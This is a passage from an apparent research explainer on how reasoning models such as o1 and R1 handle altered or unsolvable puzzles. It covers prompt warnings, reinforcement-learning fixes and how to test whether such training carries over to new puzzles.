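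The same concern applies to their results on questions without a solution. With the notice and one other unsolvable question as an example, GPT-4.5 recognised 58% of these questions as unsolvable, up from 13%. o1 rose from 14% to 41%, but R1 only from 3% to 11%. The example shows that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, and it may also make the model give that answer more often to questions that do have a solution.

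### Training on altered problems

Examples in a prompt affect only one conversation, while training could have a lasting effect. In the toy example of reinforcement learning, a modest share of altered problems was enough for careful reading to increase reward. The training by Gu and colleagues also suggests that this sort of behaviour can change, since their models learned to decline many more questions with missing information. But declining was the right response to all of those questions, whereas an altered puzzle that still has a solution requires the model to notice the change and find a different route to the answer.

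Yan and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning would easily fix the problem, because it needs some correct attempts to reward, and R1 and o1 failed most of the altered text questions in all five attempts. This obstacle may not be decisive. R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per question, which would turn up more correct answers, and questions that a model sometimes gets right would still provide a training signal.

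Warnings might help here too. With the warning in the prompt, the share of altered questions that o1 solved at least once in five attempts rose from 43% to 57%, and R1's rose from 35% to 40%. A developer could collect the correct responses that a model gives with the warning, then train it to give the same responses without it.

To find out whether the lesson carried over, the developer would need to test the trained model on altered versions of puzzles that never appeared in training in any form. A new edit of a training puzzle wouldn't be enough, because the model might only have learned to expect a change in that puzzle. The test should also include original puzzles and ordinary questions, since a model that learned to treat every familiar question as altered could score well only on the altered ones. Jang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues didn't train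 models on their altered questions, so their results can't show whether such training would carry over.
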